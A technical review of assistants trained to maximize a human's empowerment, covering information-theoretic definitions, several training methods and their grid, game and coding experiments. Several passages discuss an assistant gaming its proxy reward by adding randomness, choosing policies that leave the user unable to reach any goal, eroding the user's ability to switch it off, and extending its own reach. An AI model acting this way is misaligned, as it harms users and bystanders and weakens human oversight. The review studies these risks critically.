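# Assistants trained to maximize a human's empowerment, and what this does to the assistant's own power and to other people

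## What empowerment measures and what the assistant is asked to do

An empowerment-maximizing assistant is an AI agent or robot that learns to increase what a particular person can bring about, without first working out what that person wants. Researchers usually train such assistants by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and over many trials learns to behave in ways that increase the reward. Here the reward is an estimate of the person's empowerment, a quantity from information theory that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed in *Empowerment* as a general measure of how much control an animal or a machine has over its surroundings. They had in mind agents acting for their own benefit. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used the quantity in *AvE* to assist someone else, and to their knowledge their method was the first of this kind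 to help real people.

The *assistant* is the AI agent, the *user* is the person it serves, and a *bystander* is anyone else who acts in the same environment.

### Guessing what a person wants

Most work on assistance relies on reward inference, which means estimating from a person's behaviour what they want and acting on the estimate. The standard tool, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the observed behaviour is at least roughly optimal and looks for a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) that would explain it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two defects in this approach. First, a robot that adopts the reward it infers from watching someone get coffee each morning will try to get coffee for itself. Second, a person who performs a task efficiently often teaches it poorly, because teaching involves explaining,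 showing where things are, and letting the learner try.

Their remedy, now known as an assistance game, gives the user and the assistant the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the user knows. The assistant starts with a probability distribution over possible values of θ and revises it as the two interact. Both gain when the assistant learns about θ, so the user has a reason to teach it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later relaxed the assumption that the user acts rationally. A fair test would therefore compare an empowerment-based assistant with one that keeps revising its estimate of θ, since an assistant that guesses once and acts on that guess would be too easy to beat.

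Even an assistant that can revise its guess about what a person wants needs to have the right answer among the candidates it considers, and a tolerable model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. In a grid simulation by Du and colleagues, a robot could move heavy blocks for a simulated person trying to reach a goal cell. When the robot was wrong or unsure about the goal, it sometimes put a block on top of it. The simulated person then stood next to the block and did nothing more, so the robot received no further evidence and never corrected its mistake. A real person could presumably tell the robot it was wrong, but the example shows how acting on a wrong estimate can cut off the information that would have corrected it.

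The alternative is to improve the user's position whatever their goal turns out to be. In another example from the same paper, a robot operates four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that mistakenly infers B opens the wrong door, while one that tries to raise the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D as well would not give the person more options, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C. This approach also suggests that if heavy objects block a hallway, the robot should clear a path and let the person walk, rather than carry them to the destination it has inferred.

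*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) makes a general case against inferring what users want, because people act suboptimally, do not always know their goals, and change their minds. Its method requires only that the assistant can tell what the user's actions are in the environment. But because the assistant doesn't infer what the user wants, it may spend effort on options nobody wanted.

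### The shared environment

The user and the assistant act in the same environment, which researchers model as a Markov decision process. A state, *s*, records everything relevant at a given moment, such as where the user and the assistant are, which doors are open, and where the boxes are. At each time step the user takes an action *a*ᵤ and the assistant takes an action *a*ₐ, and a transition rule, P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᵤ, *a*ₐ), gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy, πᵤ for the user and πₐ for the assistant, gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

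This set-up is close to an assistance game, and Myers and colleagues take their notation from there. But the assistant's reward is now a measure of the user's influence and doesn't depend on θ.

### From information to empowerment

Entropy, in bits, is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. For a variable Y that takes each value *y* with probability *p*(*y*), it is H(Y) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*). A fair coin has 1 bit and a fair eight-sided die has 3. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

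I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose a person presses each of two buttons half the time, and each button lights its own lamp. Knowing which button the person pressed removes all uncertainty about which lamp lights, so the mutual information between button and lamp is 1 bit. If faulty wiring lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. If the lamps light at random regardless of the button, it is zero.

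Suppose the repaired buttons work perfectly, but the person presses the left one nine times in ten. The mutual information is only about 0.47 bits, because the lamp was already fairly predictable. Channel capacity doesn't depend on the person's habits. It is the largest mutual information that any distribution over the inputs can produce, so for the repaired buttons it is 1 bit however the person uses them. Claude Shannon developed the theory for communication lines between a sender and a receiver.

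Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent's dealings with the world as such a line. The agent "sends" a sequence of *n* actions, and what it "receives" is the reading of its own sensor at the end. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

𝔈(*s*) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | *s*)

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on action sequences, and *n* is the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the measure covers. An agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same result has zero empowerment. Work on assistants generally puts the state of the environment at the receiving end instead of a sensor reading.

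Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the maximizing distribution a device for scoring a state. It does not predict what anyone will do. Empowerment measures potential influence, so a user who sits still all day may have plenty of it.

In a deterministic environment, each action has exactly one outcome. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that knowing the actions then removes all uncertainty about the final state, so H(S | A) = 0 and the mutual information equals the entropy of the final state. That entropy is largest when all attainable states are equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of attainable states.

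Suppose a user is in a closed room of four cells and can step to a neighbouring cell or stay put. The horizon is long enough to reach any of the four cells, so there are 4 attainable states and the user has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the assistant opens a door onto four more cells, all reachable within the horizon, there are 8 attainable states and the user has 3 bits.

Because of the logarithm, later doors add less empowerment. Another four cells would take the count from 8 to 12 and add only about 0.58 bits. A door adds nothing if it is too far away to get through within the horizon, or if it leads to a room the user could already enter.

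States need not be places, either. In a second paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, put an agent on an open grid where five steps can take it to 61 different cells, which is about 5.93 bits. Close to a box that the agent can push, the figure rises as high as 7.79 bits, since two routes to the same cell may now leave the box in different positions. The gain vanishes if the agent's sensor leaves out the box. Whoever decides what a state records therefore decides, to some extent, what counts as an option. (With noise in the environment, counting no longer works and the capacity has to come from an iterative algorithm; in large environments researchers fall back on estimates.)

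### Options and habits

Capacity is calculated for the behaviour that maximizes the mutual information, which the user may never adopt. Effective empowerment is the same mutual information calculated for the user's actual behaviour, or for the behaviour the designer assumes. Myers and colleagues use the term because they can collect examples of a user's present behaviour but not of every behaviour the user might have adopted. At each step, they measure how much information the user's current action carries about the state a random number of steps later, with a larger γ meaning a later state on average. They then add up these amounts over time, with discounting. An assistant trained on this sum can accept a lower score now for a higher one later.

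For the same actions, outcomes and horizon, effective empowerment cannot exceed empowerment, because the user's real behaviour is one of the candidates in the maximization. But it can be much lower. If the user with the newly opened door still ends up only in the original four cells, each equally often, empowerment is 3 bits and effective empowerment remains 2 bits. If the user always heads for the same corner, so that anyone who knows their current cell can predict their next step, effective empowerment is zero, even though the user gets exactly what they want. Effective empowerment is positive only if the user's actions vary, whether because their goals change or because they act randomly.

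The literature does not always distinguish carefully between maximized and effective empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, one of them holding a key, and counts the key-holder as better off even if it chooses never to leave. That is correct for maximized empowerment, but the paper's formula for effective empowerment uses the agents' actual policies, so an unused key adds nothing. The key would add something if the agent were assumed to move at random, because it would then sometimes go through the door. Interpreting any reported figure for effective empowerment therefore requires knowing whose behaviour was used to calculate it.

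*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent could have, given how the environment works, from the control it believes it has. If the assistant opens the door while the user is asleep, it increases the control the user could have but not the control they believe they have, because they don't know the door is open.

### The assistant inside the channel

The user's empowerment depends on what the assistant does, because the assistant is part of the environment that carries the user's actions to their results. To compute it, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold the assistant's policy in place and average over its actions:

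P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᵤ) = Σ πₐ(*a*ₐ | *s*) P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᵤ, *a*ₐ)

Summing over the assistant's possible actions gives the channel from the user's actions to the next state. An assistant can improve this channel by changing the surroundings, as it did with the door, or just by changing how it responds to the user, up to the point of carrying out the user's commands.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared two assistant policies in the same setting. The user has four possible goals, three time steps, and a board of seven switches that no goal involves. Under the first policy, the assistant lets the switches work and blocks every move towards a goal. The user can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. These figures count whole histories, whereas the grid examples counted final states. Under the second policy, the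 assistant freezes the switches and lets the user move towards the goals. The user can attain one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or none at all, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment chooses the first policy, which leaves the user unable to attain any of the four goals.

The case shows that more bits of empowerment don't always mean more of what the user cares about. It was designed to show this, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens in practice.

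### The assistant's reach, and who else is affected

*Reach* means what the assistant can bring about through its own actions, including with tools, resources and access it has gained. One way to measure reach is to compute the assistant's own empowerment, which swaps the roles by holding the user's policy fixed and maximizing over the assistant's actions. Klyubin and colleagues noted that an agent can raise its empowerment either by moving to a place where its actions have more reliable effects or by altering its sensors and actuators. A robot that picks up a master key and a software agent that obtains a new password have both extended their reach.

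The training reward does not directly include the assistant's own power. In the version by Du and colleagues, it is the sum of a general term for things like avoiding collisions and a weighted term for the user's empowerment. Du and colleagues note that some earlier designs for computer-controlled companions in games did include the companion's own empowerment. Leaving that term out removes the most obvious incentive for the assistant to seek power, but it does not settle whether gaining power would help the assistant increase the user's empowerment, or whether the assistant would keep that power afterwards.

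The user's control over the assistant is separate from how much the assistant can do, since a very capable assistant might still follow instructions. The user may want to overrule it, make a choice that leaves fewer options open, or switch it off. A high empowerment score does not guarantee that the user can do any of these. If switching the assistant off is one of a thousand attainable states, losing that state lowers the user's empowerment by about 0.0014 bits, and almost any new option would offset the loss.

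An assistant can also disempower people it does not serve. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to organize their work. This can happen even if the assistant has limited reach and no ill intent, and the manager may remain fully in charge of it. They define a bystander's disempowerment as how far the bystander's effective empowerment, summed with discounting over the states visited, falls below what it would have been under a stated reference assistant. The result therefore depends on the choice of reference. Their experiments use an assistant that acts at random, which can itself get in people's way.

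## How assistants are trained to widen a user's options, and how well they help

To calculate empowerment exactly, a designer has to know where every sequence of the user's actions would lead, then search over all the ways the user might choose among those sequences. This is feasible in a small grid but far too slow for an assistant that learns while a person is using it. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers proposed four substitutes for empowerment that are easier to estimate. The substitutes mostly agree in simple, predictable environments but can disagree badly elsewhere.

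### Simulating where the user could end up

The earliest of these methods, by Du and colleagues, estimates empowerment from random simulations. In a grid, the program simulates 1,000 random sequences of moves, counts the different arrangements of user and blocks that result, and takes the logarithm of the count. When positions are continuous, almost every simulation ends differently, so the program instead writes each final state as a list of numbers and computes the variance. Du and colleagues call this a coarse proxy. They compared it with the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum, and both were highest with the pendulum upright.

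They tested the method in the grid with heavy blocks, where the assistant could see the blocks and the simulated user but not the goal. For comparison, a second assistant used goal inference, keeping a probability for each candidate goal and updating these probabilities after every move the user made.

In the harder layout, four blocks surrounded the user at the centre of the grid. Goal inference worked best with two candidate goals, one of them correct. The user then reached the goal in all 100 trials, in 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 55% when neither candidate was the true goal, and to 50% when every cell was a candidate. The empowerment assistant succeeded in every trial but took 4.8 steps, or 6.71 with the variance proxy. An assistant that knew the goal needed 1.91 steps.

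The gap was smaller when two blocks trapped the user in a corner. Goal inference never fell below 90% in that setup, and the variance proxy failed once in 100 trials. Du and colleagues attribute that failure to an inaccurate estimate, which can lead the assistant to cover the goal with a block.

In these results, empowerment worked better when the assistant's list of goals was long or wrong, and goal inference worked better otherwise. The results also depend on a simulated user who could not object when a block covered the goal.

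### A copilot for a difficult game

Du and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. The assistant was a copilot that shared the controls. It received the craft's position, speed and tilt, along with the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. It overrode the player's input only when it estimated that another action was better by more than a set margin.

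The researchers rewarded the copilot for landing at the right site and added a small empowerment bonus, equal to 0.001 times the variance of the craft's final position over ten random simulated flights. The comparison copilot received only the landing reward. The experiment therefore tests whether an empowerment bonus improves an assistant that also learns from the user's success. It does not test an assistant trained on empowerment alone. When the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

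They first tested simulated pilots, each with a different defect. A pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of episodes by itself, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the bonus. For a pilot that never fired the main engine, the bonus raised the success rate from 2.8% to 10.8%. It made no real difference for a pilot that tended to repeat its previous action (38.4% without the bonus, 37.3% with it). The fourth pilot did nothing, yet the bonus raised its success rate from 5.9% to 9.7%. This pilot had no control to increase, so a higher success rate can come from the copilot's own flying.

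In the main study, 20 people each played 25 practice episodes, then 50 episodes with each copilot. They did not know how the two copilots differed, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. The copilots kept learning during play. Players landed successfully in 17% of episodes with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the copilot that had the bonus, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

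The study gives good evidence that the bonus improved landings, but only weak evidence that it made players feel more in control. In a questionnaire, players rated their control over the craft at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having asked several questions. After the correction, players still rated the copilot with the bonus significantly higher on only one question, whether it made parts of the task easier. Their comments suggested that it steadied and slowed the craft but gave them less control of the side thrusters, which most of them could work with.

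### Measuring choice by entropy

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained assistants to increase what they call another agent's choice. They defined it in three ways, each cheaper to compute than the one before:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the user can reach in *n* steps. In a deterministic environment its logarithm is the user's empowerment.
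- Entropic choice is the entropy of the user's state *n* steps ahead, H(Sₙ | *s*). It takes account of how likely each state is, and it can never exceed the logarithm of the discrete count.
- Immediate choice looks only one step ahead and assumes that different actions always lead to different states. The entropy of the next state then equals the entropy of the user's policy, H(πᵤ(· | *s*)), and nobody has to simulate the environment at all.

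Entropic choice is closely related to empowerment, but it keeps only the first term of the mutual information, H(S) − H(S | A). In a deterministic environment the second term is zero, so the two measures agree for the same user behaviour.

Their test environments included grids, a foraging game, a game of tag and a resource game, all with simulated users. In the door grid, the user wanted an apple on the far side of a door that stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. A choice-based reward suits this case because holding the door open lets the user reach more cells. In the dead-end grid, by contrast, the apple lay in a dead end, where the user had little choice. The user could get the apple without help, but the assistant could block the entrance, so helping only meant staying out of the way.

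In the foraging game, a user and an assistant had to stand next to the same apple to collect it. The researchers first trained the user with a cooperative partner, then fixed the user's behaviour and replaced the partner with a new assistant. They rewarded the new assistant only for how much immediate choice the user had, not for collecting apples. It was about as helpful as an assistant trained directly on the user's reward.

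In the tag game, adversaries that had learned to chase the user pursued it in an open space. Three assistants, again rewarded for the user's immediate choice, learned to protect the user. When an adversary is on one side, a fleeing user has few sensible directions to run, so its behaviour becomes predictable and its immediate choice falls. The adversaries caught the user less often than when the assistants were trained on the user's actual reward. The researchers suggest that this was because the user is rarely caught, which gives the assistants little to learn from, whereas immediate choice gives a signal at every moment.

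For both games, though, the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the user's policy, which they could do because the user was a program. An assistant serving a person would have to estimate the policy from the person's behaviour, and its estimate might be poor.

### When randomness passes for control

Variance and entropy both measure how varied the user's future is, but a future can be varied even if the user has no influence over it. Suppose the user ends up in one of four end states, each equally likely whatever the user does. The entropy of the end state is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, but the mutual information between action and end state is zero, because knowing the action doesn't help an observer predict the end state.

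A lift makes the comparison concrete. The building has floors 1 to 4, and a user presses each of the four buttons equally often.

| What the lift does | Entropy of the button pressed | Entropy of the final floor | Variance of the final floor | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the floor on the button | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.25 | 2 bits |
| Goes to a random floor | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.25 | 0 bits |
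| Goes to floor 1 for the lower two buttons and floor 4 for the upper two | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2.25 | 1 bit |
| Never moves | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 bits |

Only mutual information ranks the lifts by how much control the user has. An assistant rewarded for the entropy of the final floor has no reason to repair the random lift. It would gain reward by turning the third lift, which gives the user some control, into the second, which gives none. Variance scores the third lift above a fully working one because it depends on how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Immediate choice, which measures the entropy of the button pressed, is 2 bits in every row, even the one where the lift never moves.

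Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy assumes any noise is the same in every state and small next to the effect of the user's actions. Equal noise adds the same variance everywhere, so it cannot change which state scores highest. If some states are noisier than others, the assistant can raise its reward by steering the user towards them. An assistant could also add noise itself, for example by shuffling the furniture at random, which would make the future more varied without giving anyone more control over it.

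### Learning what the user's action changes

Myers and colleagues went back to mutual information and found a way to estimate it from experience, without simulating the environment. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations, trains neural networks to turn three things into lists of numbers:

- the current state together with the user's and the assistant's actions, written φ(*s*, *a*ₐ, *a*ᵤ);
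- the current state with the assistant's action only, written φ′(*s*, *a*ₐ);
- a later state, written ψ(*s*⁺).

The training is contrastive, meaning the networks learn to distinguish real pairs from false ones. A real pair is a moment and a state that followed it in the same run, while a false pair matches the moment with a later state from elsewhere in the data. Training adjusts the networks so that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results gives a high score for real pairs and a low score for false ones.

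After enough training, the score for φ and ψ approximates, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much likelier the later state is given this state and both actions than it is in general. The score for φ′ and ψ approximates the same thing for someone who doesn't know what the user did. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

log [ P(*s*⁺ | *s*, *a*ₐ, *a*ᵤ) / P(*s*⁺ | *s*, *a*ₐ) ]

plus a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. This difference is the assistant's reward. Averaged over what happens, it gives the mutual information between the user's action and the later state.

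The random lift is no longer a problem, because pressing button 3 there leaves the probability of reaching floor 3 at one in four, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. In the working lift, pressing button 3 raises that probability from one in four to certainty, so the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 2 bits.

Training cycles through collecting experience with the user, updating the networks and improving the assistant's policy by reinforcement learning. A greedy version that used only the current step's reward did far worse than the standard version, which discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. An assistant sometimes has to make several moves to clear a block before the user gains anything.

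The networks learn from the user's current behaviour, so they estimate effective empowerment. The assistant also learns by trial and error, which is easier to do with a simulated user than with a person.

### When more empowerment means more reward

Myers and colleagues also proved a theorem about when effective empowerment helps users get what they want, which to their knowledge was the first formal link between the two. It assumes the user has a reward function, although the assistant never learns it. It also assumes the user is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the reward they can expect after taking that action. When β is 0 the user acts at random, and as β grows they choose the best action more reliably.

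Write 𝓔 for effective empowerment, measured with natural logarithms, and J for the user's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. For γ close enough to 1, meaning a long enough horizon, the theorem states that

√𝓔 ≤ (β/*e*) J, or equivalently J ≥ (*e*/β) √𝓔.

With β = 2 and 𝓔 = 0.09, for instance, the user's average reward is at least 0.41. The proof has three steps.

1. In the very long run, where the user ends up no longer depends on any single action or on where they started. It depends on how they behave in general, which in turn depends on their reward function. So anything the user's actions reveal about the distant future, they reveal by way of the reward function, and the information they carry about the future cannot exceed the information they carry about the reward function.
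2. Actions reveal the reward function only if different reward functions lead the user to act differently. A Boltzmann-rational user acts almost at random when no action is much better than another, so informative actions mean that something is at stake in the choice. The proof turns this into a limit: the information cannot exceed the square of β/*e* times the expected reward.
3. Combining the first two steps and taking the square root gives the theorem.

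The theorem depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the user's reward function is drawn evenly from all the ways of distributing reward over states. J is then an average over every goal a person might conceivably have, most of which would not interest any particular user. The theorem gives each state the same chance of mattering to the user, much as empowerment counted every flip of the irrelevant switches in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example.

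The other assumption is that every state always remains reachable, given enough time. The first step of the proof relies on this assumption, because otherwise the distant future might still depend on what the user did at the start. The assumption excludes environments with irreversible steps, where people often most want an assistant to be careful.

Even when both assumptions hold, the theorem gives only a minimum for the reward. Raising effective empowerment raises that minimum, but the actual reward could be well above it and could fall while the minimum rises. For the same 𝓔, the minimum is also lower for a more rational user, because β is in the denominator. The theorem gives a reason to expect that empowerment and reward often go together, but whether they do for a given user has to be tested experimentally.

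### Harder grids and a shared kitchen

In their first experiment, Myers and colleagues reused the 2020 grid with blocks and added harder versions with 5, 7 and 10 blocks instead of the original 2. On the easiest version, their assistant eventually matched the variance-based one but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it earned considerably more reward than the variance-based assistant, which did worse than one that acted at random. Assistants that inferred the user's goal or reward also failed on every version except the easiest.

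The second experiment used Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks prepare dishes in an awkward kitchen. The "human" cook was a program trained to imitate recorded play. In the scores below, higher is better.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Reward inference | Variance method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
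| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method performed best in all three kitchens, beating a random assistant by 21%, 40% and 32%. The random assistant is the most informative comparison because reward inference did no better than random behaviour in two kitchens and much worse in the third. Beating these versions of reward inference doesn't show that the method would beat a well-built assistance game.

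One episode in the ring-shaped kitchen shows how the assistant learned to help. It waited for the other cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, even though a different pot nearby was almost full. Filling that pot might have produced a dish sooner, but following the cook's lead let the cook's action have more effect.

No real people took part in either experiment, and Myers and colleagues note that people may not behave like the simulated users. In 2025, Yang and colleagues used grids again to measure how a bystander's control changes when an assistant serves only the user. The same year, a group that shared several members with Myers's team applied the idea to language models and tested it with human programmers.

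### Writing the obvious and stopping at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often begin well but then keep writing and make choices that belong to the programmer. A programmer who accepts a long suggestion then has to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. To prevent this, the paper proposes a training method called Empower, which trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has something to decide.

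A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Empower uses these probabilities to decide how long a suggestion should be. It takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point *n*, and looks for the longest continuation that a language model π̂ finds sufficiently likely:

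*i*\* = the largest *i* for which −log₂ π̂(next *i* tokens | first *n* tokens) < η

The researchers set the threshold η by hand. The condition is equivalent to keeping the probability of the whole continuation above 2^−η. Suppose the next four tokens in the program have probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6. Multiplying them in turn gives the continuation a probability of 0.99, then 0.96, 0.91 and 0.55. With η = 0.32, the probability must stay above about 0.80, so the continuation ends after the third token. The researchers then fine-tune the assistant (train it further on a narrower set of examples) to produce exactly this continuation when given the program up to the point where the continuation begins.

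All of this happens on stored text before any user is involved, and it requires neither reinforcement learning nor people to rate suggestions. The model that estimates likelihood is given only the code so far, not the programming problem, so a passage can't count as obvious just because the model has solved the problem.

The connection with empowerment comes from an inequality. The information that the programmer's next token carries about the later text is

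I(next token; later text) = H(next token) − H(next token | later text) ≤ H(next token)

where each term also takes the code so far as given. A token that is easy to predict therefore has low effective empowerment, and the programmer loses little if the assistant writes it. To estimate the uncertainty, Empower uses a single sample: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next.

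Here too, an entropy replaces mutual information, which has its own side effect. If the later text is the complete program and nobody deletes anything, that text contains the next token. The last term is then zero, and effective empowerment is just the next token's unpredictability. An arbitrary variable name counts as much as an equally unpredictable choice of algorithm, though the programmer probably cares far more about the algorithm. An assistant trained this way may stop at a trivial choice, leaving the programmer a few extra keystrokes to type. It may also make an important decision for the programmer if most programmers would have decided the same way.

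### Simulated and human programmers

In the main simulated test, one language model played the programmer and a smaller one played the assistant. In each of up to 50 rounds, the assistant made a suggestion, and the programmer accepted or rejected it and added up to ten tokens of its own. Ellis and colleagues used 554 competition problems and counted a solution as correct only if it passed every test. They compared Empower with untrained assistants, some limited to short suggestions, and with assistants fine-tuned to write the next 10 tokens, the next 20, or a random number of tokens.

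Empower had the highest success rate in all six pairings of two simulated programmers with three assistants, though the size of the gain varied considerably. When Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the assistant, 28.2% of programs were correct with Empower, 17.0% with the untrained assistant and 9.7% with the assistant fine-tuned on the next 20 tokens. The paper's headline gain of 192% roughly matches the gain over the fine-tuned assistant; the gain over the untrained one is about 66%. With Qwen3-8B as the assistant, Empower reached 21.8% and an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens reached 19.8%, a gap about the size of the uncertainty in each figure.

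The comparison with the other fine-tuned assistants is the best evidence for the stopping rule itself. They all learned from the same programs, but their training examples ended at different points. An arbitrary cut-off gave much worse results than one based on predictability. The published results show which assistant was better, but not how much any of them helped, because they don't include a simulated programmer working alone.

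Ellis and colleagues also scored each correct program by how much effort it took, multiplying its value by 0.999 raised to a power. The exponent was 0.1 times the number of tokens read plus 0.5 times the number written, so a correct program that took 200 tokens of reading and 100 of writing scores about 0.93. Empower also came first on this measure in all six pairings. It did not always have the highest acceptance rate, because programmers tend to accept very short suggestions whether or not these get them closer to a working program.

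Eighteen people then tested the method by writing Python to simulate either a player walking on a grid with lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Each participant worked alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants in random order, an Empower assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which during a session.

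Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other assistant (p = 0.015). Empower's suggestions were also rated more relevant by 61%, but that result could easily be due to chance. Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, and they later deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower (9.56 compared with 12.91). Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were roughly half as long.

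People rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. Empower had the higher acceptance rate but made fewer suggestions, so it had roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person, compared with about 21 for its rival. Participants seem to have liked an assistant that bothers them less and leaves less to clean up. The study gives no figures on whether they solved the problem more often or more quickly, so it supports a claim about what people preferred, but not yet about what they could accomplish.

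Two features of the study make it harder to attribute the preference to the empowerment objective. The comparison assistant had no fine-tuning, so some of the preference may reflect training on short, accurate completions of any kind. The threshold was also much looser. After a pilot, the researchers set η to 4, which lets a training example continue until its probability falls to about 6%, compared with 80% in the simulations. The four-token example above would have continued past the uncertain fourth token. Training at that setting still limits completions somewhat, but they go well beyond what is obvious.

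Competition problems are also short and self-contained, and Ellis and colleagues note that everyday code often differs from them in style and difficulty. They suggest that the same approach could suit assistants that act on a user's behalf, taking the actions that the user would predictably have taken. Such an assistant would need more access than one that completes lines of code, and these experiments did not test how it would use that access.

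### The methods compared

| Method | What it estimates | Horizon | Setting | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Number of distinct end states in grids; variance of end states elsewhere | A fixed number of simulated steps | Block grid with a simulated user; Lunar Lander with 20 people | Successful landings rose from 17% to 33% when the bonus was added to a landing reward |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Number or entropy of future states; entropy of the user's next action | *n* steps, or one step for immediate choice | Grids, foraging, tag and a resource game, with simulated users | About as helpful as training on the user's reward in foraging, and better in tag |
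| Myers and colleagues | Mutual information between the user's action and a later state, learned by contrast | A random number of steps, with the rewards summed over time | Grid with up to 10 blocks; Overcooked with an imitated human | Scores 21% to 40% above a random assistant in Overcooked |
| Ellis and colleagues | Predictability of the user's next text, as an upper bound on effective empowerment | The next token, extended until the text becomes too uncertain | Competition programming with simulated programmers and 18 people | Highest success rate in all six simulated pairings; 78% of people preferred it |

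## What the experiments show about the assistant's own reach

To show whether this kind of training leads an assistant to extend its own reach, an experiment needs an environment that contains something the assistant could gain, such as a key, a tool, a password or a store of supplies. Researchers also have to measure the assistant's own empowerment, or at least count what it acquires. The experiments on all four training methods met neither condition.

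The same goes for work on robots that move among pedestrians. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof trained a robot to preserve the empowerment of the people around it. *In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) uses people's empowerment to evaluate such robots.

Two other designs include the assistant's own empowerment in the objective, so they have to calculate it. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton built companions for a video game (*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, 2016), and Salge and Polani proposed general guidelines for robots (*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, 2017).

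| Experiment | What the assistant could do | Could it gain new actions, resources or access? | Did anyone measure its own empowerment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, block grid | Move a block to a free neighbouring cell | No | No |
| Du and colleagues, Lunar Lander | Replace the player's thruster command with another | No | No |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues, grids, foraging and tag | Move around; collect apples together with the user | No | No |
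| Myers and colleagues, block grid and Overcooked | Move blocks; carry ingredients and dishes | No, apart from items it carried for a while | No |
| Ellis and colleagues, programming | Suggest text | No | No |
| van der Heiden and colleagues, navigation | Choose its speed and direction | No | No |
| Baddam and colleagues, navigation | Choose its speed and direction | No | No |
| Guckelsberger and colleagues, dungeon game | Move, shoot or wait | No | Yes, as part of the objective |
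| Salge and Polani, simulated robots | Move around | No | Yes, for each position of the robot |

Seven rows have "no" in both columns. Those experiments cannot show a drive to gain reach, and they cannot rule one out. A robot that takes no keys in a building without keys might or might not take them elsewhere. (Yang and colleagues measure a bystander's empowerment as well as the user's, which answers a different question.)

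An assistant's own empowerment can change even when its set of actions is fixed, and in the simpler settings it would have taken little compute to calculate. In the block grid with a single block, the assistant can move a block on open floor to any of four cells, which gives the assistant log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment one step ahead, leaving aside the option of doing nothing. If the block is in a corner, the assistant has only two possible moves and 1 bit. So an assistant that moves blocks into corners to clear the user's path reduces its own empowerment. Whether the trained assistants tended to do this is unknown.

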